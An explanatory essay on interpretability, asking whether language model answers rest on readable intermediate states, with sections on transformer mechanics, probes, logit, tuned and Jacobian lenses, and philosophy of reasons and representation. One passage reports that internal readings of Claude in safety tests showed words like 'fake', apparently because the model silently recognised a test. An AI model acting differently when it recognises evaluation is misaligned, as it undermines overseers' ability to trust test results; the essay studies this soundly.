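# Whether an AI Model's Answers Rest on Readable Intermediate Representations or on Opaque Processing

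## The question and how a language model computes an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network takes to get from a question to an answer. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to recover those steps. One question they study is whether the network reaches a correct answer through intermediate conclusions that a person can find inside it and read, or through processing in which researchers find no such conclusions.

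In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied the company's Claude models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". A person would probably answer in two steps, first identifying the animal as a spider and then recalling that a spider has eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so the text alone doesn't show whether anything corresponding to "spider" occurred inside the network. Researchers call this a two-hop question because its answer depends on an unstated intermediate fact.

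### From text to a next word

Before the network runs, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training. Any list of numbers the network computes while processing an input is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list at each token position has 4,096 numbers, according to the description of *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made files for reading that model's activations.

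Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that they pass these lists through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). The list at a given token position is the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

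$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list for the token, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the updates from the two parts of layer $k$.

The update $a_k$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes weights for that position and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. In the spider prompt, attention can carry information about "webs" to the last word, "is", where the model has to produce its answer.

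The update $m_k$ comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by a large table of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second table. MLPs transform the information attention has gathered, and much of the recall of stored facts, such as how many legs an animal has, seems to happen in them.

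After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more table, the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives a score $s_i$ for each token $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For the spider prompt, "8" ranks highest. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces the next token. To write a longer text, the model appends that token to the input and runs another forward pass.

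A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. So if the network computes "spider" before "8", it must identify the animal in an earlier layer than the one where it finds the leg count. Researchers therefore look for intermediate conclusions in the middle layers.

### Concepts as directions

Those 4,096 numbers are unlabeled, and examining them one by one does not help much because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A direction is also a list of numbers, $\phi$. To measure how strongly an activation $h$ expresses the concept, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results, which gives $\phi^\top h$.

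Suppose activations were lists of two numbers instead of 4,096, and the "spider" direction were (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so "spider" is strongly present. The activation (4, −3) has the same magnitude but scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so "spider" is absent. If the assumption holds, adding a positive multiple of the direction to an activation should make the network behave as if the concept were more strongly present, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

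Networks appear to use many more directions than they have dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so a measurement along one picks up a little of the others. Some noise is therefore expected even when everything works.

Researchers dispute how far the assumption holds. The strong version is that directions are the best description of every concept in the network, and the weak version is that they work for some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, because simple classifiers can pick out many concepts along single directions and pushing activations along them changes behaviour in the expected way. They also list a fair number of counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the assumption as a useful approximation. They add that a concept, meaning a reusable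 unit of information inside a network, may not match anything people have a word for.

An intermediate representation is an internal state (often a component along some direction) that encodes something the model computes while producing its answer.

### Four ways to reach "8"

If the middle layers produce a state for "spider", later layers use that state to produce "8", and a researcher's tool can detect the state, then the computation is staged and has a readable intermediate state. The Anthropic study found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Spider" appeared in readings from the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

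The same two stages could also run on a state that no available tool picks out. The network's representation of the animal might not match "spider" or any other single word, and Anthropic's tool can only name concepts that have a one-token name in the model's vocabulary. It shows "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together, and it might miss a more diffuse concept entirely. The same study documented a state that Claude uses and the tool misses. When Claude continued a passage whose lines all break near a certain width, it broke its own lines at about the right column. This requires some running measure of line length, but no numbers appeared in the tool's readings.

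Another possibility is direct computation, in which the network never represents "spider". The words "webs", "legs" and "eight" often appear together in writing about spiders, so training may have linked the first two directly to the third. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appeared near "United States" in the training text, a model can answer correctly without working out the year. They therefore exclude any question whose cue and answer might have appeared together in the training text, which would rule out the spider question.

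There is evidence that language models compute some answers directly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found many correct answers with no detectable trace of the intermediate fact. For instance, a model gave the birth year of a film's director, but the readings showed no sign of the director.

Finally, "spider" might be present and readable even though the model computes "8" another way. The state is then idle, meaning that the model does not use it for this answer. A model given a description of a spider might still represent "spider" because doing so can help it predict later text, even if the next word does not depend on it.

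*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a case of this kind in arithmetic. The task was to give the digit at place $D$ of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The textbook method is to divide $N$ by $B^D$, drop the fraction, and take the remainder on division by $B$. With $N = 347$, $B = 10$ and $D = 1$, that gives 34 and then 4. A transformer got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of number and base held out from its training, and simple classifiers could read the textbook method's intermediate values from its activations. But when the researchers traced how information about $D$ reached the output, the route they found did not carry those values. The model kept information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly separate and combined it late. A result from one arithmetic task cannot establish how common idle states are in large language models, but it does show that a model can contain a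 readable state and give a correct answer without using that state to produce it.

Real networks can mix these cases. Because the residual stream is a sum, a direct association between "webs" and "8" can contribute part of the score for "8" while a staged computation through "spider" contributes the rest. The answer then rests partly on "spider", and a yes or no would be misleading.

The spider prompt is also a poor test of whether staged computation happens without written steps, because the shortcut is so easy. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that no earlier text could have linked the cue to the answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) uses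 real facts in unlikely pairings, such as asking which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

A model is unlikely to have memorized a link between Tesla and radon. Results like these are therefore decent evidence that something inside the network carries the intermediate fact, but they don't show whether anyone can read it.

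### Two meanings of "opaque"

Someone who calls the route to "8" opaque might mean that no state for "spider" exists anywhere in the computation, or that one exists but present tools cannot read it. People often confuse these two claims, but failing to find a state is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. "Opaque" cannot mean that the activations are inaccessible, because anyone who has the model's weights can print all of them.

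*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a small experiment that used two tools to read the same network. The network was Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, and the prompt was a close variant of the spider prompt. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation, showed "spider" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens, which accounts for what later layers typically do to an activation, had "spiders" as its top word from layer 22 to layer 24. A researcher using only the logit lens could easily have concluded that the network had not yet formed the concept at layer 22.

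The newer tool, the Jacobian lens, also produces little that makes sense to Anthropic's researchers in roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers. They say they do not know whether this is because of the models or the lens. Concepts without a human name are a harder problem. A tool might locate the state that represents such a concept, and an experiment might show that the answer depends on it, but people could still be unable to say what it stands for. It seems fairest to count that state as unreadable for now, though it may never become readable.

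This difference matters in practice because two networks that both output "8" may answer the next question differently. A network that first identifies the animal as a spider has a good chance of also getting the number of eyes right, if it has learned that fact. One that links "webs" and "legs" directly to "8" might well give 8 as the leg count of the fall webworm, a caterpillar that spins webs. As Barez and colleagues point out, tests of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish a robust method from a brittle shortcut when both give the same results on the test. A readable intermediate state also makes an answer easier to check. If the network outputs "6", a researcher can see whether it had the wrong animal or the wrong leg count. Readings can also reveal information that the model computes but leaves out of its output. In safety tests of Claude, Anthropic's researchers found words such as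 "fake" and "fictional" in the readings, apparently because the model had recognized the scenario as a test, even when it wrote nothing to that effect. A person who relies on such readings to find unstated reasons will miss any in states the tool cannot read, and may mistake a state that had no effect on the model's behavior for a reason.

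## What it means for an answer to rest on an intermediate state

A readable "spider" in the middle layers may be idle, so finding one does not settle whether the answer "8" rests on it. It seems reasonable to say that an answer rests on an intermediate state to the extent that four conditions hold:

1. Presence: the state occurs while the model processes the input, and it carries information about the intermediate conclusion in a form that later layers can use.
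2. Dependence: the state helps cause the output.
3. Fit: a change in what the state stands for changes the output to match. If "ant" replaces "spider", the answer becomes "6".
4. Generality: all this holds across inputs and across uses of the state, such as a question about eyes instead of legs.

The list is similar to the conditions that *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives for when an internal state represents something. Those conditions describe what a system can do in general, whereas resting on a state concerns a particular answer. A model could represent spiders well and still not use that representation to answer a given prompt.

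"Carries information" has a precise sense here. The mutual information between two variables $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is the average surprise at learning its value, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows $Y$. Let $X$ be the animal in the prompt, with spider and ant equally likely, and let $Y$ be the internal state. Then $H(X)$ is 1 bit. If the state always differs between the two animals, the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the state is the same for both, it is 0, and the state can't be what makes the model answer "8" for one animal and "6" for the other.

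Carrying information about something is a very weak standard for representing it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They also discuss the retina, whose output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing. A transformer's starting lists are similar. Together they determine the prompt, and therefore which animal it describes, before any layer has run, so the layers can only make that information more usable. Researchers often count information as usable if a linear classifier can read it out, but Baker and colleagues note that this makes an assumption about what the rest of the system can do.

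Othello-GPT illustrates why an answer should be said to rest on an intermediate state only if it depends on that state. Li and colleagues trained this transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses it at length. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to encode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

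An answer can depend on a state even if removing that state would leave the answer unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, an article on what it is to hold a belief for a reason, describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the center. Either the corner legs or the center leg could hold the table up alone, so it would stay up without the center leg, even though that leg was helping to support it. Similarly, a direct association between "webs" and "8" could keep "8" as the model's top answer after a researcher removes "spider".

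Fit rules out causes whose content makes no difference to the effect. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto that someone can use only to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets and helps dry the floor, but the floor would be just as dry if the map showed Montreal. Similarly, removing an internal state can spoil an answer without showing that the state's content mattered, because later layers then receive numbers unlike any they usually handle. Getting "6" after swapping in "ant" is much harder to explain unless the layers use the state to represent the animal.

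One successful swap might still be a fluke. It also leaves open what the state represents, since a state that affects only leg counts might mean "eight-legged animal" rather than "spider". Philosophers disagree about how much generality to demand. Yetman reports that Harding (2023) defines representation relative to a task, and objects that a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. For a single answer, it seems best to treat generality as a matter of degree. Generality still matters for interpreting a state. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports activations that predict whether a model will treat a sentence as coherent, most strongly in layers 17 and 18. The model's errors suggest that these activations represent something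 vaguer than impossibility, like "this statement resists an ordinary reading".

### A table that contains every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour of typed conversation by looking up each reply. English has finitely many words and people type at finite speed, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one, and types its next line. After each new sentence, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine would answer every question sensibly, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote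 the list.

Block used the example to argue against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to behave sensibly. It also shows that no test of inputs and outputs, however long, can establish that an answer rests on an intermediate conclusion.

The lookup table is a hard case for the four conditions. If its conversations are arranged as a tree, the machine's only internal state is its current position. After the spider question, that position carries information about the animal, and the output depends on it. An engineer who moved the machine to the position that follows a question about an ant's legs would get "6", so even fit seems to hold. But the machine has no state for the animal that is separate from the question. The entries for a spider's legs and a spider's eyes have nothing in common that an engineer could exchange for "ant" in both, so the table fails on generality. For the same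 reason, replacing all of a network's activations with those from another prompt reveals little about whether the network works in stages, since the new answer would appear either way.

Some critics of language models think of them as smaller, fuzzier versions of Block's table, which nobody could build. Yetman replies that a plain lookup table can't handle inputs outside its entries, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. When Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the tree of possible moves, 99.98% of its moves on ordinary games were still legal. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model numerical color codes with their names, then asked it to name colors from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names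 at random. The model did about as well (36%) when they rotated the whole color space, which made each pairing unfamiliar but kept the relations between colors.

A fuzzier table could generalize somewhat, for example by sorting words by the letter pairs they contain and so giving "kitty" the same French translation as "kitten". Yetman already counts those groupings as representations, which seems right, so there is no sharp line between lookup and staged computation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that memorized fragments, shallow rules of thumb and more general mechanisms coexist in the same model. On that view, one has to ask which mechanism produced a given answer, because it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is a lookup table.

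### A state that causes the right answer by accident

A well-known problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification, is that one belief can help cause another without justifying it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a person suddenly sees Sylvia, becomes rattled and spills hot tea on their leg. The belief that they see Sylvia helps cause the belief that their leg hurts, but is not part of their evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

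Something similar could happen in a network, because directions in a crowded activation space overlap. The "spider" direction might by chance also raise the score for "8". The state would then help cause the right answer without the network retrieving how many legs a spider has. Swapping in "ant" should reveal this, because the swap would remove the push toward "8" without favoring "6". The "ant" direction could also happen to raise the score for "6", but such coincidences are very unlikely across twenty animals.

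The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to state a general difference between proper and deviant causes. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes as reasons. This rules out the Sylvia case but would be far too strict for a transformer, where a state in layer 15 affects the output mostly through later layers. "8" would then rest on little except the last few states before it. Ru Ye requires that the person believe the reason supports the conclusion, and that this belief bring about the causal link, but it is hard to say what would count as such a belief in a network. John Turri requires that the causing manifest a cognitive trait, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. This requirement is the easiest of the three to apply to a model, since one that regularly goes from an animal to its leg count has something like a habit, and swaps across many animals would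 reveal it. According to Blake-Turner, causal theories remain popular despite the problem of deviant causes, and their defenders have started to appeal to dispositions of this sort.

### What gives a state its content

Fit presupposes that the state stands for "spider". Philosophers have several theories of what gives an internal state its content, and Goldstein and Levinstein apply the main ones to language models.

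Informational theories start from the link between a state and what it indicates, as smoke indicates fire. Fred Dretske required that the state make the indicated fact certain under suitable background conditions, while others require only that it make the fact more probable. Successful probes are evidence of such a link. These theories have difficulty explaining how a state can misrepresent something. Baker and colleagues consider a brain area that responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces. If content is just information, the area correctly represents "face or outlet", and its response to an outlet is not an error.

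Two kinds of causal theory are easy to confuse. One kind concerns a state's effects. Jerry Fodor, for example, required that representations be able to produce behavior, and the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board representation are evidence that some states in a transformer can. The other kind concerns how the state came about, and a skeptic can object that spiders have never caused anything in a text-only model. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that spiders cause people to write about them, and that this writing shapes the model.

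On structural theories, relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick's rotated colors fit this well. But matching structures are easy to find. Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, observe that two rows of cars in a parking lot can have the same structure without either representing the other, so something must also make use of the match.

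According to teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its function, meaning whatever explains why evolution or some other process selected it. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it persisted because it helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights similarly, by keeping changes that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that these changes, unlike mutations, aren't random. Teleological theories can also explain error, since a state whose function is to register spiders is mistaken when it responds to something else.

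Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations by the standards of all these theories. They acknowledge contrary evidence, including work suggesting that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules. They also allow that the conditions can be met to varying degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

Researchers gather several kinds of evidence about the same state. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches experiments to Harding's criteria. A successful probe suggests that a state carries the information, and a drop in performance after the state is damaged suggests that the model uses it. If pushing the state toward the correct value improves performance, the state had probably misrepresented the input. Beckmann and Queloz describe comparable evidence for a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds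 to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described its own physical form as the bridge. This shows that the direction strongly influences Claude's answers, but it is a poor test of fit, because the bridge is irrelevant to a question about Claude's body.

The choice of theory hardly matters for the spider prompt, because the same probes and swaps provide evidence under every theory. It matters more when a state may be wrong. Suppose a prompt describes a harvestman, an eight-legged relative of spiders, and the model forms its usual "spider" state and answers "8". On a purely informational theory, the state might just mean "spider or harvestman". On a teleological theory, the model has probably misidentified the animal but still reached the correct answer.

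### Causing an answer and justifying it

If the model did misidentify the harvestman, its answer meets all four conditions but still has bad grounds. The conditions concern only what produced the answer, whereas justification depends on whether that was a good reason to give it. Bondy and Carter make the corresponding point in *Well-Founded Belief* about people, who often hold a belief for bad reasons even though they have good ones and the belief may be true.

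Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is the standard hard case. The lawyer finds a complicated argument that correctly shows his client is innocent of a murder, but strong emotion keeps it from convincing him. He believes the client is innocent only because he trusts tarot cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, whereas Alvin Goldman denied that the belief was justified. Marshall Swain tried to preserve Lehrer's intuition by allowing a belief to be based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. A model is in much the same position as the lawyer if it has a "spider" state but gets from "webs" to "8" by a direct route that doesn't use that state. Even if the model would use the state when the direct route failed, this answer does not rest on it. Goldman's view is therefore the better guide to what the model actually did.

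A person can also have a reason without being able to state it. A worker who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex, for example, could be nearly always right but unable to say how. None of the four conditions requires a system to be able to report its states, so the worker's verdicts may well rest on some visible feature of the chicks. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes bar patrons who see subliminal messages about hot pretzels and come to believe that the bar sells them. A patron who responds reliably to such messages might plausibly know that the bar sells pretzels. Not all philosophers tie reasons to causes in this way. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists one account that appeals to what people would say to defend their beliefs. That account fits language models poorly, because a model's explanation of its answer is another output with its own causes.

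Should anyone trust the chick sorter, or a model whose workings nobody can read? The argument against goes roughly like this:

1. People should trust an answer only if someone can check that it has good grounds.
2. The grounds of an answer are the intermediate conclusions it rests on.
3. When processing is opaque, nobody can read any such conclusions.
4. So people should not trust answers that come from opaque processing.

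Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* gives some support to the demand that an answer's grounds be checkable. Science and the professions developed their standards for human reasoners, whose claims others can trace to evidence. Kelly argues that language models reproduce the form of such claims without the link to particular evidence.

Reliabilists reject the demand because they hold that a belief is justified if a dependable process produced it, whether or not anyone can inspect the process. One could also accept the demand but deny that the grounds have to be inside the system, since the worker's record of correct sorting is a good reason to believe the next verdict. Either view would justify complete trust in Block's table, even if the table is no more intelligent than a toaster.

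The reliabilist reply defeats the argument as a general claim, because people rely on thermometers and their own eyesight without knowing how either works. But a process is dependable only over some range of cases, and its record of success covers only the cases someone has tried, which may not include the fall webworm. The record is also weaker evidence if the model can recognize a test, as Claude sometimes did. Readable intermediate states are therefore most valuable where past performance is a poor guide to the next case.

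### Perception and unconscious inference

Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, suggests another way out of the argument. He allows that people may know some things without having reasons, but insists that knowledge by inference requires a good reason. Perception is a natural candidate for knowledge without reasons, since a person recognizes a face at once and usually can't say how. Someone might call a model's opaque processing "perception-like" in this sense, but such processing could still have intermediate states.

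Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, held that perception is itself a kind of inference. Only effects on the nerves are directly available, and the visual system arrives from them at an idea of their cause without the person being aware of it. Size is a good example. By a rule called Emmert's law, the perceived size $S$ of an object is proportional to its perceived distance $D$ times the angle $\theta$ that it takes up at the eye:

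$$S \propto D\,\theta$$

On the inferential view, the visual system first estimates distance from cues and then uses that estimate to compute size. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a picture of a receding railway track. They take up the same visual angle, but the upper one appears farther away. If it appears 1.5 times as far away, this view predicts that it should look 1.5 times as long, and people do see it as longer. The drawing resembles a crude version of the "ant" swap because it alters the distance estimate and the perceived size changes to match.

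If this account is right, perception has intermediate states that the perceiver cannot access. Michael Rescorla, whom Ludwig and Munroe quote, notes that even a painter who attends to the light reaching the eye has no access to the steps by which the visual system arrives at a surface's color. Vision scientists can still study those steps from outside. For language models too, whether the system can report its intermediate states is a separate question from whether researchers can find them.

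Ludwig and Munroe deny that any of this is really inference. They start from Paul Boghossian's condition that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. The person looking at the bars doesn't do this, so something inside the visual system would have to. It would be a little agent with beliefs, goals, and concepts such as angle and multiplication, and there is no evidence for one. Such an agent wouldn't explain much anyway, because either its thinking requires further agents, and the explanation never ends, or simpler machinery can explain its thinking and could have explained perception without it. Nico Orlandi, whose work they summarize, argues on different grounds that inference isn't the best explanation of why vision succeeds.

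In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Kiefer (2017) defends the literal reading with a less demanding definition of inference, as a change in what a system accepts that makes the whole more coherent and tends to preserve truth. The change need not be deliberate. One objection is that people also infer badly, for instance when they interpret a test result without considering how common the disease is. Kiefer's preferred answer is that they reason correctly about the wrong problem, since their conclusion is what Bayes's theorem would give if half the population had the disease.

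Ludwig and Munroe seem right that the visual system does not reason as a person does, and Kiefer can avoid their objection only by using "inference" more broadly. But Ludwig and Munroe still think talk of inference is useful, because it describes the causal organization of vision and helps predict illusions. Whatever one calls the distance estimate, the perceived length of the bars can still depend on it.

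## Reading an intermediate state from activations

Researchers usually begin with the first of the four conditions, presence. To find out whether a model has a state for "spider", they record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, then use a tool to turn the recorded activations into something a person can read. The main tools differ in where the labels come from. The researcher supplies the labels for a probe, a lens takes them from the model's own vocabulary, and a sparse autoencoder produces directions that someone has to name afterwards.

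### Probes

A probe for animals works like the one that identified the Othello squares. A researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves an activation $h$ from each, and labels it with the correct animal $y$. A linear probe then computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)_y$$

where $A$ is a table of numbers with one row per animal and $b$ is a list with one number per animal. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $-\log p(y \mid h)$, which is small when the correct animal gets a high probability. The model's own weights stay fixed. The output is a probability for each animal, and the usual measure of success is accuracy on prompts left out of the training.

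According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many kinds of information in activations. Researchers looked for properties such as syntactic category and sentence length.

A probe can be accurate even when the model doesn't represent the intermediate state, because the probe may have learned to work it out from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The Othello probe raised the same doubt, which applies equally to a probe for "spider". That probe might detect the word "webs" in the activation and learn the link to "spider" itself.

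Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to test the same probe on a task that the model could not have helped with. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to name each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can only do well on this task by identifying each word and memorizing its label. They defined

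$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Because the MLP probe could memorize almost any labeling, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the MLP's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

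Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because it depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activation. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to extract from the first layer. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe.

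A control task also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes on hidden states from the reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write before an answer. The probes predicted whether copying a state into another run would produce a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by identifying a state's position. In one control, the researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states from the same position, which preserved that shortcut and removed any other link between state and label. All 50 of the main probes did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

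A probe meant to detect "spider" could instead detect a cue word in the prompt, such as "webs". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* guards against this by varying the cues. To get a direction for an unstated intermediate, the researchers averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. A direction that picks out both "the animal that spins webs" and "the animal that bit Peter Parker" is unlikely to represent "webs".

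Even a good probe detects only a property that its designer thought to look for. A researcher who trains probes for twenty animals will learn nothing about a state that represents the animal's habitat.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the model's final scores are

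$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is the rescaling left out earlier, and the sum contains the updates from all layers after layer $\ell$. The logit lens drops that sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the top few as a description of the activation.

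This works if the middle layers encode "spider" along the same direction that makes the last layer output "spider", but often they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the encoding changes gradually from layer to layer. For two of the models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top word in more than half the layers was often the word the model had received as input.

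Their alternative, the tuned lens, corrects for the drift with a learned table $A_\ell$ and a learned list $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities $q$ close to the model's final probabilities $p$. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

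$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is 0 when the two match. The target is the model's own output and not a set of correct answers, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. By this standard the tuned lens is a clear improvement. Belrose and colleagues also showed that the directions with the most influence on the lens tend to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

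But the same objective makes it a poor tool for finding intermediates. Suppose the model's final output gives "8" a probability of 0.9. A researcher who wants to know how the model gets to its answer would ideally see a middle-layer reading of 0.9 for "spider" and 0.05 for "8", but that reading has a KL divergence of at least 3.4 bits from the final output. A lens that predicts "8" directly can get close to 0 whenever the activation holds enough clues to guess the answer, such as the presence of "webs" and "legs", even if the model has not yet worked anything out.

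The Anthropic study observed this on a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate was "Mars". The study numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, even in layers where the Jacobian lens ranked "Mars" first. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In roughly the first third of the layers, removing $b_\ell$ made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to the logit lens's, so the tuned lens's better predictions there came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

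The tuned lens may still be the right tool for measuring how early the final answer becomes predictable, since it predicted the output best at every depth.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also corrects for drift, but it takes the correction from the effects of activations on later layers. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$th output number per unit of change in the $j$th input number, for very small changes. Here the input is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens uses the average of these tables over positions and over many texts:

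$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The method would be the same as the logit lens if $J_\ell$ left every activation unchanged. Anthropic's researchers computed $J_\ell$ by averaging over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, though in their tests using as few as 10 still gave better results than the other two lenses. Once they have $J_\ell$, reading an activation takes little more than one multiplication and the model's usual output step.

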